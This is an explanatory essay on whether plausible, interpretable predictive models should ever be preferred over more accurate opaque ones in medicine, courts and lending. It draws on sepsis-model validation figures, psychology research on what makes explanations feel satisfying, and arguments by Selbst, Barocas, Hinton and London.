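# Plausible Explanation Versus Accuracy in High-Stakes Decisions

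## The question and the terms it needs

Predictive models are computer programs that use recorded facts about a case to estimate something unknown about it. Hospitals use them to predict which patients will soon become seriously ill, courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and banks to predict whether a borrower will repay. Some of the most accurate models work in ways nobody can follow, and others rely on patterns that are easy to state but sound absurd. People who act on a model's output may then have to choose between a more accurate model and one that makes more sense. They disagree about whether making sense should ever outweigh accuracy when someone's life, freedom or livelihood is at stake.

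A large insurance corporation once had to choose between a more accurate model of its customer records and one it could understand. Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, had built the company a neural network, a program that finds patterns by adjusting many numerical connections until its outputs match known answers. He could not explain the network to the client, so he also offered a less accurate model made of rules he could put in simple terms. The company chose the rules. "They could relate to [it] more," Malioutov said. Aaron Bornstein, who reported the case in Nautilus in 2016, describes the client as mathematically sophisticated and says every percentage point of accuracy mattered to its business.

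Bornstein gives no accuracy figures for either model, so we can't tell whether preferring the less accurate one made little difference or was a serious mistake. To judge that, we would need to know what kinds of errors each model made, what exactly the staff disliked about the network, and who was harmed by the extra errors.

### How a model learns, and what accuracy hides

Most models that inform decisions about people come from supervised learning. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* illustrates the method with cats and dogs. A human labels each example, and the program learns a mapping from features such as ears and tails to the right label, which it can then apply to new animals. A medical risk model can be built the same way from hospital records, with each record labeled by what later happened to the patient.

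A model can fit its training examples closely and still fail on new patients. Before relying on a model, developers therefore validate it by testing it on cases that were not used in training and whose outcomes are known, either from old records or in live use. The accuracy that matters is how often the model is right on such cases.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran such a test on a program in use at hundreds of US hospitals. Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can shut down organs and kill. The program, which the software company Epic Systems sells, gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. For their comparison the researchers set the alarm at whatever score would catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in each health system. At Emory Healthcare, in Georgia,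 that score was 37. Scaled to 1,000 patients (strictly, 1,000 hospital visits), Emory's results look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed sepsis | 21 | 14 | 35 |
| Did not develop sepsis | 58 | 907 | 965 |
| Total | 79 | 921 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model flags, which here is 21 out of 35, or 60 per cent. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it correctly does not flag, which is 907 out of 965, or 94 per cent. Overall accuracy is the share of all outputs that were right, which is 928 out of 1,000, or 92.8 per cent. A program that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy, 96.5 per cent, because it would be right about the 965 patients without the condition, but it would miss every case. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, makes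 the general point that when a condition is rare, always guessing the common answer scores well but has no clinical value.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the alarm score. Lowering that score catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. The area under the curve, or AUC, does not depend on the alarm score and measures only ranking. It is the chance that, in a random pair of patients where one developed sepsis and the other did not, the model gave the septic patient the higher score. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. Emory's figure was 0.90, so the model correctly ranked about 30,400 of the 33,775 such pairs in the table. The AUC does not measure calibration, the match between stated risks and actual frequencies. A model may rank patients well and still give every one of them a risk twice as high as the truth.

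Measured accuracy also varies by site. The same program, tuned to each site, reached an AUC of 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.82 at the University of Michigan. Its predecessor did worse when outsiders tested it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled their studies and found an AUC of 0.65, while Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. Anyone who claims that a baffling model is more accurate than a sensible one should specify the measure used and whose patients the models were tested on.

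### Models people cannot follow and rules people cannot make sense of

An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. With an opaque model, or black box, people cannot follow the path from input to output even when they can inspect the whole model.

A model can be secret without being hard to understand. Epic's first sepsis model was proprietary, but it was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Zerilli counts regression among the methods that pose no serious difficulty for explanation. An expert could read the model's formula if it were published, whereas publishing a neural network would give the expert a great many numbers and little idea of how they combine. Zerilli classes human beings with neural networks, and he places long rule lists and large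 collections of decision trees between that group and regression. A trained person can inspect these intermediate models piece by piece but can't hold the whole in mind.

Developers who want to keep an opaque model can add a post hoc explanation, which a second method generates after the model produces its output. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes most such explanations as simplified approximations of the model, such as a list of weights for how much each input mattered near one particular prediction. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. Whether approximations do so is a separate dispute.

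In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) give separate names to being unable to follow a model and being unable to make sense of it. They call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot comprehend them. They identify four mathematical properties that let people work out in their heads what a model will do: the output changes at a steady rate as an input rises (linearity), or at least always in the same direction (monotonicity), it does so without sudden jumps (continuity), and there are few inputs (low dimensionality). Neural networks are usually nonlinear and have many inputs. AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs, contains over 60 million weights, and the computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Bornstein that to understand it, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers."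 Yet its answers need not seem odd. For example, it separates Shih Tzus from Pomeranians, and anyone who knows dogs can check the results.

A model is nonintuitive when it rests on a relationship for which people can find no sensible explanation. Selbst and Barocas take an example from the legal scholar Pauline Kim: employees who installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stay longer in their jobs. An employer could turn that into a one-line hiring rule that anyone could follow. Further disclosure would add nothing, because the whole rule is already visible, but people would still not know why it should hold. The chief analytics officer of the company involved guessed that people who change browsers are informed consumers who make active choices, and he may be right. Selbst and Barocas deliberately avoid the word "counterintuitive" here because hardly anyone had a belief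 about browsers and job tenure for the rule to contradict.

Plausibility is the degree to which an output or its stated reason fits what people already believe about the subject, so it differs from simplicity. Malioutov's remark about the insurer could refer to either. The staff may have been able to work through the rules but not the network, or the rules may have agreed with what they already thought about their customers. Malioutov added that the client's people "really value intuition highly", which suggests that the rules matched their beliefs but doesn't settle the matter.

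### Explaining an output and defending it

Suppose an employer rejects an applicant under the browser rule and tells her so. She has a complete and faithful explanation, but she will still want a justification, which would tell her why anyone should hire on that basis. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller says that a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how it was made. Legal writing can tie explanation and justification more closely together. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which must also show that the decision was right and just.

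Miller's looser arrangement seems to fit predictive models better, because a hospital can defend a model by its validation results without explaining how it works. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) would call that an epistemic justification, which concerns whether the output is reliable. A moral justification concerns fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people affected. The paper suggests that reliability may be a precondition for these, since an unreliable model will almost inevitably be unfair too. But reliability is not enough, since the browser rule might predict job tenure very well and still be an indefensible way to decide who gets a job.

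Selbst and Barocas argue that, in practice, people rely on intuition to get from an explanation of a rule to a justification for it. They accept a rule that seems sensible but have no basis for judging one that seems strange. The strange cases are the ones where accuracy and plausibility diverge.

### Three ways to overrule a model

Overruling a model here means choosing plausibility over accuracy. The insurer did this in advance by choosing the less accurate model. The resulting loss of accuracy is spread over all later decisions, but the company can at least measure it beforehand by validating both models on the same records.

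Some scholars and regulators favour the narrower measure of barring inputs that have no intelligible link to the outcome. Kim would make it unlawful for an employer to rely on an unexplained correlation if the resulting model also disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. The Federal Reserve Board has recommended that each input to a credit model have a "nexus" with creditworthiness. How much accuracy is lost depends on how much the barred input adds to the remaining ones. Selbst and Barocas object that a strange input may be a legitimate signal of a trait nobody has identified yet, in which case the bar discards a true pattern because it is unfamiliar.

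A person can also leave the model and its inputs alone and veto a single output. Vetoes may make the combined result better or worse than the model alone, depending on whether the person rejects the right outputs. This is easy to misjudge, as the Emory table shows. A doctor who dismissed all 79 alarms would be right 58 times, nearly three times in four, but would turn away 21 patients with sepsis.

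Someone can reject one of these practices and insist on another, as a team at Duke University's hospital did. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch, a neural-network model the team developed for the emergency department. On the hospital's past records, it consistently detected more sepsis cases early than the clinical scores and other machine-learning methods they compared it with. The team made no deliberate effort to explain the model's outputs, and told staff in a one-page fact sheet that it was not interpretable and did not give reasons for a high score. They were unwilling to give up early detection for a model that was easier to understand.

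The team gave the model no authority to diagnose or treat patients. When it rates a patient as high risk, a nurse calls the attending physician, who decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. At the team's threshold for high risk, only about one in five alerts was correct, so physicians had many occasions to reject one.

The team cared so little about interpretability because doctors have no single agreed definition of sepsis and only partly understand how it arises, so there was no settled medical account for an explanation to match. Sendak and colleagues add that clinicians routinely rely on laboratory tests without knowing much about how they work. They concluded that clinical decisions need explanation but a model's outputs do not. They were writing about their own product, and a clinical trial of its effects was still under way, so their account is better evidence that the two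 attitudes can coexist in a working hospital than that patients benefited.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

The obvious test of whether a decision is high-stakes is how much harm an error could do. At Duke, about one in ten patients who develop sepsis die during the same hospital stay. A missed case can kill, while a false alarm leads to a telephone call, takes some of a doctor's attention and perhaps results in treatment the patient did not need. But false alarms add up. An earlier warning system at Duke produced over 100 pop-ups a day for certain high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications.

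A severe error is not always irreversible. A bank that wrongly refuses a mortgage may do serious harm, but it can sometimes reverse the refusal on appeal. A court that wrongly jails someone for a year can release them but cannot give back the year. Trying out a strange model to see whether it works is less risky when people can undo its errors.

It also matters whom an error harms. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, recommends asking of any clinical AI tool what happens when the model is wrong and who bears the consequences. The insurer's preference for rules presumably cost it mostly its own money, which a company is free to spend on peace of mind. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's question, whether a cancer patient should prefer a machine surgeon that cures more people but cannot explain itself, also leaves the choice with the person at risk. But a doctor, judge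 or loan officer who picks the model that seems more sensible risks somebody else's life, liberty or money.

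## What makes an explanation seem reasonable

When people call a model sensible, they are partly reporting a feeling, and psychologists have run many experiments on what produces it. An explanation tends to seem reasonable when it fits what the listener already believes about causes, when it is simple, and when it is easy to tell as a story. These are decent rules of thumb, because most everyday beliefs about causes are true enough to get by on. But experimenters have raised and lowered the feeling without making the explanation any better or worse, which is a problem if hospitals or courts rely on it to choose a model.

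### Fit with belief, and a story to tell

Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people read a newspaper article about an invented neuroscience study. Readers who already agreed with the result judged the study sound and its neuroscience persuasive, while those who disagreed rated the same study poorly. Some of this is defensible, since someone with strong evidence against a claim may reasonably suspect a mistake in a study that supports it. But a doctor who discounts a model whenever it disagrees with her will learn nothing new from it.

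Stories can make people more confident without giving them any more evidence. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how likely the United States was to break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. People thought a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break was more likely than a break with no cause mentioned. That can't be right, because every break that follows an invasion is also a break. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it. Lombrozo also cites studies in which jurors' decisions varied depending on whether witnesses appeared in random order or in an order that followed a causal narrative.

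### A taste for single causes

Simplicity is harder to study because simple explanations are often more likely to be true. In an experiment by the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall, people heard that a woman named Cheryl was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had caught a virus. They may have liked having a single cause, or they may have correctly seen that three separate causes were unlikely to occur together.

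Lombrozo pulled these possibilities apart with made-up diseases on an alien planet. An alien called Treda has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, while two other diseases cause one symptom each. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent of them chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. In a second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, from which they could work out how many would have both of the other two by chance. Each student saw one of eight sets of numbers, with 18 students to a set. Five of the sets came out like this:

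| Aliens with the single disease | Aliens expected to have both other diseases | Students who chose the single disease |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 94% |
| 50 | 56 | 89% |
| 50 | 73 | 61% |
| 50 | 100 | 67% |
| 50 | 504 | 39% |

In the last row, the two-disease explanation is ten times as likely, and more than a third of the students still found the single disease more satisfying. Lombrozo calculated that the students, as a group, used the frequencies about correctly but behaved as if one cause was roughly four times as likely as two before they saw any numbers. With 50 aliens against 100, this initial bias turns odds of 1 to 2 for the single disease into 2 to 1, and two-thirds of the students did choose it.

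A preference for simplicity can be reasonable. As Lombrozo points out, a complicated hypothesis can fit chance patterns in a data set closely and then fail on new cases. But the students already had the frequencies, and nothing in the problem justified giving the simpler explanation four times the weight those frequencies supported.

The preference can also distort what people remember. In a third experiment, 108 students watched slides that showed which aliens tested positive for each disease, chose an explanation for Treda's symptoms, and then estimated how common each disease was. Under 7 per cent of the aliens had the single disease. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely, students who chose it estimated on average that 8 per cent had the single disease, while students who chose the single disease estimated 19 per cent. A similar gap appeared when the two-disease explanation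 was ten times as likely, but that gap alone was not statistically significant. Lombrozo thinks the choice came first and inflated the estimate, because the overestimates appeared only where the simple explanation was improbable. If Lombrozo is right, a doctor who has settled on a simple explanation for a patient's decline may then misjudge how common the condition is, which would make it harder to notice that the explanation is unlikely.

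Giving students the relevant number was a fairly effective remedy. In the third row of the table, 61 per cent of students chose the single disease. When Lombrozo told another group that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, so that nobody had to multiply anything, the share fell to 17 per cent. When Lombrozo asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, 46 per cent still chose the single disease, which is not reliably different from 61. The students needed the number more than a reminder to think about probability. Someone choosing between an odd model and a sensible one might likewise do better if they could see both error rates.

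People don't always prefer single causes either. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, an experiment with 544 adults, found the preference strongest in cases like Treda's, where either one cause or two could explain two independent effects. The preference was modest when there was only one effect to explain, and it reversed with a different causal structure. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other studies in which people preferred longer explanations, or ones with more causes. So a developer can't assume a model will seem reasonable just because it is short.

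### The feeling of understanding

People judge whether a model's stated reason makes sense by comparing it with their own understanding of how the thing works. That understanding is often shallower than they think. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 with ordinary objects such as zippers and can openers. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, from shallow to deep, and rated 48 items on it. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was greater for mechanisms than for national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta.

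*Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reproduced the drop in ratings for political policies, with a much larger sample than earlier studies had used. A more hopeful finding, that explaining a policy makes people's opinions about it less extreme, has not replicated consistently. There is also some dispute about what the drop means. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact, partly because "How does this work?" can ask for either. If so, some participants were less deluded than the word "illusion" implies, because they had answered an easier question about operating the device, though they would still be badly placed to judge a claim about its mechanism.

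People can also feel that they have received an explanation when they have not. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested this on 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts, using explanations of 18 findings from psychology. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation said that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one said that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which repeats the finding. Some participants saw these explanations with an added statement that brain scans had linked the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which explained nothing further. All three groups rated the good explanations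 as more satisfying than the bad ones. But the irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations. It did not raise experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of the good ones.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test in two ways, with mixed results. Over 14 years, they gave the curse-of-knowledge item to 887 biology and biochemistry students, who rated the good explanation highest when it came without the neuroscience. Their online study, with 430 participants and all 18 findings, came closer to the original result, with neuroscience raising ratings mostly among people with less expertise. A meta-analysis they cite, which pooled 60 experiments and 13,800 participants, found a small but statistically clear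 effect on laypeople. The better-known claim that pictures of brains make explanations more convincing has less support. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, found little evidence for it and noted that Weisberg's experiment, sometimes cited in support, did not use images.

The oddest result in the replication, which has little to do with neuroscience, is that people on average found circular explanations slightly satisfying, even though they explained nothing. On a scale from −3 to +3, the circular explanations averaged 0.20 and the good ones 0.89. Even some experts with years in academia gave the circular ones a 2 or a 3.

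The philosopher J. D. Trout argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and that it owes a good deal to overconfidence and to hindsight, the habit of finding an outcome obvious once it is known. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports his conclusion that satisfaction and accuracy often diverge. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) makes a similar case and extends it to scientists. The experiments partly support Trout. People felt they understood things they couldn't explain, and they found an explanation more satisfying when someone added a useless sentence to it. Still, participants on average preferred good explanations to circular ones, so the feeling is some evidence that an explanation is good, but weak evidence compared with a validation result.

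### When expert intuition deserves trust

Some of the same researchers are less pessimistic about incomplete explanations. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, grants that laypeople's explanations are coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that scientists' may not be so different. He argues that science still works because of how scientists learn to use other people's understanding. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that every explanation of a complex world is incomplete, but that this needn't be a problem as long as scientists treat explanations as provisional and use methods that can expose the gaps. A doctor's rough understanding of pneumonia can have many gaps and still be good enough to catch a gross error.

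The reliability of an expert's intuition depends on how the expert acquired it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert judgment, sets out two conditions for trusting such intuition. Certain cues in the environment must reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn these patterns through practice with prompt feedback. Confidence is not one of the conditions, because people can feel sure of themselves in fields where neither condition holds.

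A radiologist meets the first condition fairly well, because a fracture looks much the same from one patient to the next. But she gets more feedback on some calls than on others. When she calls a shadow suspicious, a biopsy may soon show whether she was right. If she wrongly calls a scan clear, the tumour may be found years later at another hospital, and she may never hear of it. Her disagreement with a model is therefore better informed by feedback when she is worried about a shadow that the model rates as harmless. If the model flags a scan that looks clear to her, the output may seem absurd, but she is relying on the kind of call she has had the least feedback about.

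A parole board does worse on both conditions. What a prisoner does after release depends heavily on whether he finds work and whom he meets, which the board can't know at the hearing. The board may not learn of a new offence for years, and the people it refuses to release can't show that they would have stayed out of trouble, so it could be far too strict for decades without seeing any evidence of it. A model trained on parole records also lacks outcomes for the people who were refused, but it can draw on thousands of outcomes that no single board member has followed up. A member's feeling that the model's reasons are odd is therefore weak evidence against the model.

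A forecaster who predicts the state of the world in thirty years has hardly any comparable cases to learn from and may not live to see the outcome. By Kahneman and Klein's test, the forecaster's intuition deserves very little trust. But the long wait also means nobody can yet show that a thirty-year model is accurate, so someone who chooses a plausible explanation over the model isn't rejecting proven accuracy.

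### Right, wrong and merely strange

Even people with well-trained intuition can't judge some of the relationships a model finds. Selbst and Barocas argue that intuition is good for identifying relationships that are obviously right or obviously wrong. For example, past payment history obviously predicts default. A pneumonia model's finding that asthma lowers the risk of death is obviously wrong, and anyone who knows a little about either disease would question it. Other relationships are just strange, and people have nothing to check them against.

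A favourite example of an obviously wrong model is a neural network built to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, a post hoc explanation method, and found that the network relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas give three reasons why people find the example so compelling: anyone can recognise snow, see that it is not part of a wolf, and tell a story about how the mistake arose, since wolves tend to live in snowy places.

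In a footnote, the two authors admit that while writing the passage they remembered the finding but disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow, and had to look it up. The story would have seemed just as plausible for huskies, which pull sleds. The network was still wrong to rely on the background, because a background is not part of an animal, whichever animal had the snow. But the story about why it went wrong, which felt like part of the proof, added no support to that conclusion.

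Selbst and Barocas think machine learning is most valuable when it finds strange relationships, because a program that finds only what people already expect adds little to what they know. They assert this without measuring it, and it may be overstated, since a model can also gain accuracy by weighing familiar facts more precisely than people do. But the relationships it finds in familiar facts can also be strange. The legal scholar Winnie Taylor described a real credit-scoring system that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, but only 27 if they had lived there for two years. Applicants did not get 39 points again until they had lived there for seven and a half years. Length of residence is an ordinary thing for a lender to ask about, so a rule that bars only unfamiliar inputs would still allow this scoring.

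### What to do with the strange ones

Selbst and Barocas find two policies for handling relationships in a model that intuition can't judge. Computer scientists tend to keep a strange relationship unless someone shows that it is wrong. The researchers behind the asthma and snow examples wanted a person to review the model and remove obvious mistakes, but to leave in whatever was merely puzzling. Some legal scholars would discard a strange relationship until someone justifies it. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, for instance, imagine a hiring model that relies on musical taste, which correlates with both job performance and membership of a legally protected group. If nobody can explain why musical taste should predict good work, they would presume that the model is really detecting group membership and require the employer to prove otherwise.

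A hospital that keeps strange relationships by default will rely on some flukes and quirks of record-keeping that nobody recognised, while one that discards them by default will lose some true patterns and whatever accuracy they brought. Suppose a share *p* of these relationships are genuine, each genuine one brings a benefit *B*, and each false one does harm *H*. Keeping them does more good than harm only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. If a false pattern does four times as much harm as a genuine one does good, a hospital should keep strange relationships only when more than 80 per cent of them are genuine. Nobody knows that share in general, but testing a relationship on new records from other places will eliminate many of the flukes.

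Both policies require further scrutiny only for relationships that seem strange, so neither helps catch a false relationship that sounds right.

The web browser example shows that a good story is not enough to establish that a relationship is right. The company's analytics officer explained the browser rule by saying that people who change their browser make active choices. But someone could as easily say that people who won't put up with the software they are given won't put up with a dull job either, and will leave sooner. Because a story can be found for either direction, having one doesn't test the relationship. The employer can test it by checking whether the pattern holds among new employees at other firms, which requires no story at all.

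Selbst and Barocas imagine that the pneumonia model had relied on a history of skin cancer instead of asthma, and say that not even an expert could tell an intuitive story about it. But there seem to be at least two such stories. Some patients take drugs that suppress the immune system, which raise the risk of skin cancer and of serious infections, so the link might be genuine and worth keeping. Or patients who have had skin cancer might see doctors more often and get treatment for pneumonia earlier. They would then look safer in the records only because of the extra care, which would be a reason to be very careful with the link. Both stories are plausible, so plausibility isn't enough to choose between them.

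A hospital could choose its default for each strange relationship according to the harm an error would cause. If the model wrongly rated skin cancer patients as higher risk, some would get a bed they did not need, but if it wrongly rated them as lower risk, doctors might send home people who were about to die. It would make sense to keep the first relationship unless someone shows it is wrong, and to discard the second unless someone shows it is right. To check either one, staff would have to find out where the records came from and how those patients were treated. Selbst and Barocas recommend a similar approach to strange relationships in general, which is to ask how the developers built the model, what data and goals they started with, and what they tried and rejected.

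## The argument that accuracy should decide when lives are at stake

Investigating every strange relationship in a model takes time, and some people think most of that time is wasted. If a model makes fewer deadly mistakes than the alternatives, they argue, a hospital should use it whether or not anyone can make sense of its reasons. The argument has four premises:

1. Decision-makers owe the people affected by a decision the option with the fewest expected serious errors, unless something outweighs that duty.
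2. The opaque model is that option.
3. Once developers have validated the model, the plausibility of an output adds no information about whether the output is right.
4. Nothing else that a plausible explanation offers outweighs the lives lost by choosing a less accurate option.

If all four are true, decision-makers should use the opaque model, however absurd its outputs seem.

"Expected" means weighted by probability, so ten patients who each have a 10 per cent risk of death count as one expected death. The word "serious" is there because overall accuracy can favour a model that misses every patient with a rare disease.

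Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The next section, on whether an understandable model has to be less accurate, tests premise 2, and so does the section on overruling, because a model can't save lives if doctors ignore it. The section on implausible outputs tests premise 3, using cases such as the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. The section on trust tests premise 4, and the section on whether people are owed reasons tests premise 4 and the duty in premise 1.

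### A surgeon that cures more people

In February 2020 Hinton asked his Twitter followers to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between two surgeons. A black-box AI surgeon cures 90 per cent of its patients but can't explain how it works, while a human surgeon cures 80 per cent. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. A ban would leave 100 more of every 1,000 patients uncured, so anyone who favours a ban must think an explanation is worth that many lost cures.

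Someone who would pick the human surgeon can still oppose banning the AI one. Hinton also stipulates that the AI is better, so his question tests premise 4 but assumes premise 2.

The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied that they should talk about the 10 per cent of patients the AI fails to cure. Perhaps its training data contained too many white men, she suggested, and it consistently did worse for women and Black people. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on the exchange, sides with Crawford. To see how much her reply changes, suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients resemble the people in the training data and 200 do not, and that the human surgeon does equally well with both groups:

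| | Patients | AI cures | Human surgeon cures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well represented in the data | 800 | 752 (94%) | 640 (80%) |
| Poorly represented in the data | 200 | 148 (74%) | 160 (80%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |

Hinton's figures are still correct, but a patient in the smaller group is better off with the human surgeon. If the hospital sends each group to the surgeon who cures more of them, it cures 752 + 160 = 912 people, which is more than if either surgeon treated everyone. So Crawford is right that the answer depends on who the patient is. A ban would still be a bad idea, because it would cure 12 more people in the smaller group but 112 fewer in the larger one.

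Her reply also does not support requiring the AI to explain itself. The hospital found the better policy through subgroup validation, counting cures separately for each group, and nobody had to know how the AI decides where to cut. An AI surgeon that could explain every incision might still cure only 74 per cent of the smaller group.

*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* adds that the best policy depends on how much the AI's failures overlap with the human surgeon's. If both fail only on the most severe cancers, and the AI can handle more of them, everyone should go to the AI. But if the AI fails on oddly shaped tumours and the human fails on small ones, a patient with a large, oddly shaped tumour should go to the human. The 80 per cent is also an average over many surgical teams. Some teams may do better than the AI, and others may have good figures because they take easy cases.

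Subgroup figures are harder to get than the example suggests. Suppose the hospital had sent 200 patients from the smaller group to each surgeon and seen those 148 and 160 cures. If the surgeons were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of six points, by the usual statistical standard, the hospital would need about 770 such patients for each surgeon. It would also have to know which groups to compare, and there are many ways to divide up patients.

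Some understanding of the model helps, because staff who know that few women were in the training data know to check the results for women first. But according to the essay, they should not assume that the AI will fail wherever it has little training data, and should look at which patients it actually cures.

### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

Hinton's surgeon is imaginary. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made a fuller case for putting accuracy first, using the history of medicine.

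London thinks medicine mostly lacks the kind of expertise a structural engineer has. She can explain why a bridge will stand because she knows what each material can bear and can calculate the loads. Aristotle called this knowledge *techne*, a practical skill joined to a theory of why it works. He also described "empirics", people with long experience and no theory, who often got better results than people who had only theory. For example, an empiric who knows that eating chicken keeps people healthy is more useful to a patient than a theorist who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean.

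London thinks doctors are often in the empiric's position. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it helps. Doctors also adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that go beyond any trial, relying on associations they couldn't fully describe.

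Aspirin and lithium show that a treatment can work without an explanation. London's other examples are treatments that failed despite good explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an operation that removes far more than the tumour, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Doctors also gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, then restored their bone marrow with a transplant of their own cells. The larger dose was supposed to kill more of the cancer, but this treatment failed too. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying at a higher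 rate than those who weren't.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which London does not mention, is an even clearer case. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The investigators admitted only patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug, then randomly assigned 755 of them to one of these two drugs and 743 to a placebo. They reported in 1991 that 63 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 on the placebo. The drugs had raised the death rate from 3.5 to 8.3 per cent, or about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 people treated, even though they suppressed these patients' extra beats as expected.

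We can't tell from examples like these how often plausible theories mislead doctors, because London chose theories that failed, and plenty of others turned out to be right. Drug development is more informative. London reports that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use, and that half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. A drug at that stage usually has a sensible account of how it works, as well as promising results from animals and smaller human trials. Companies sometimes drop a drug for commercial reasons, so not every failure means that a theory was wrong, but a sensible account is clearly a poor substitute for a trial.

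London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients get some other benefit that makes up for the errors. This criticism does not apply to a hospital that tests two models, finds little difference between them and picks the simpler one.

The heart-drug trial is also a warning to people who trust accurate models. Extra heartbeats did predict death, and a model that used them would have been more accurate. The doctors wrongly inferred that removing the predictor would remove the danger. London accepts that predictive models can lead people into this kind of mistake. One model associated a negative cocaine test in a patient's record with a higher chance of returning to hospital, but staff can't learn from that association how to prevent the return. He suspects that interpretable models are especially risky because people may mistake a readable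 list of predictors for a list of causes. His worry is reasonable, but he offers no evidence of how often this happens.

### The conditions on the argument

London doesn't think a high accuracy figure is enough to justify using a model. He would allow each model to perform only the tasks it has been validated for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test it on several datasets from different settings and find out where its accuracy drops. Before doctors rely on it, researchers should compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, which follows new patients forward in time, and measure results that matter to those patients. If people already do the task, researchers should test them too. Hospitals should then keep auditing the model, because patients and treatments change.

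These conditions exclude a lot. By London's standard, for example, Sepsis Watch's good results on Duke's old records did not show that patients were better off.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when a model has been tested only on old records. Doctors can prescribe lithium without knowing its mechanism because randomised trials have tested it. When chance decides who gets a drug, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in their results to the drug. A test on old records shows only how well a model's outputs match what happened, not whether patients would have done better if someone had acted on those outputs.

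The sepsis program at Emory flagged 21 septic patients. If doctors had started treating 15 of them before the alarm, the program could have helped at most six, yet its sensitivity and AUC would be the same.

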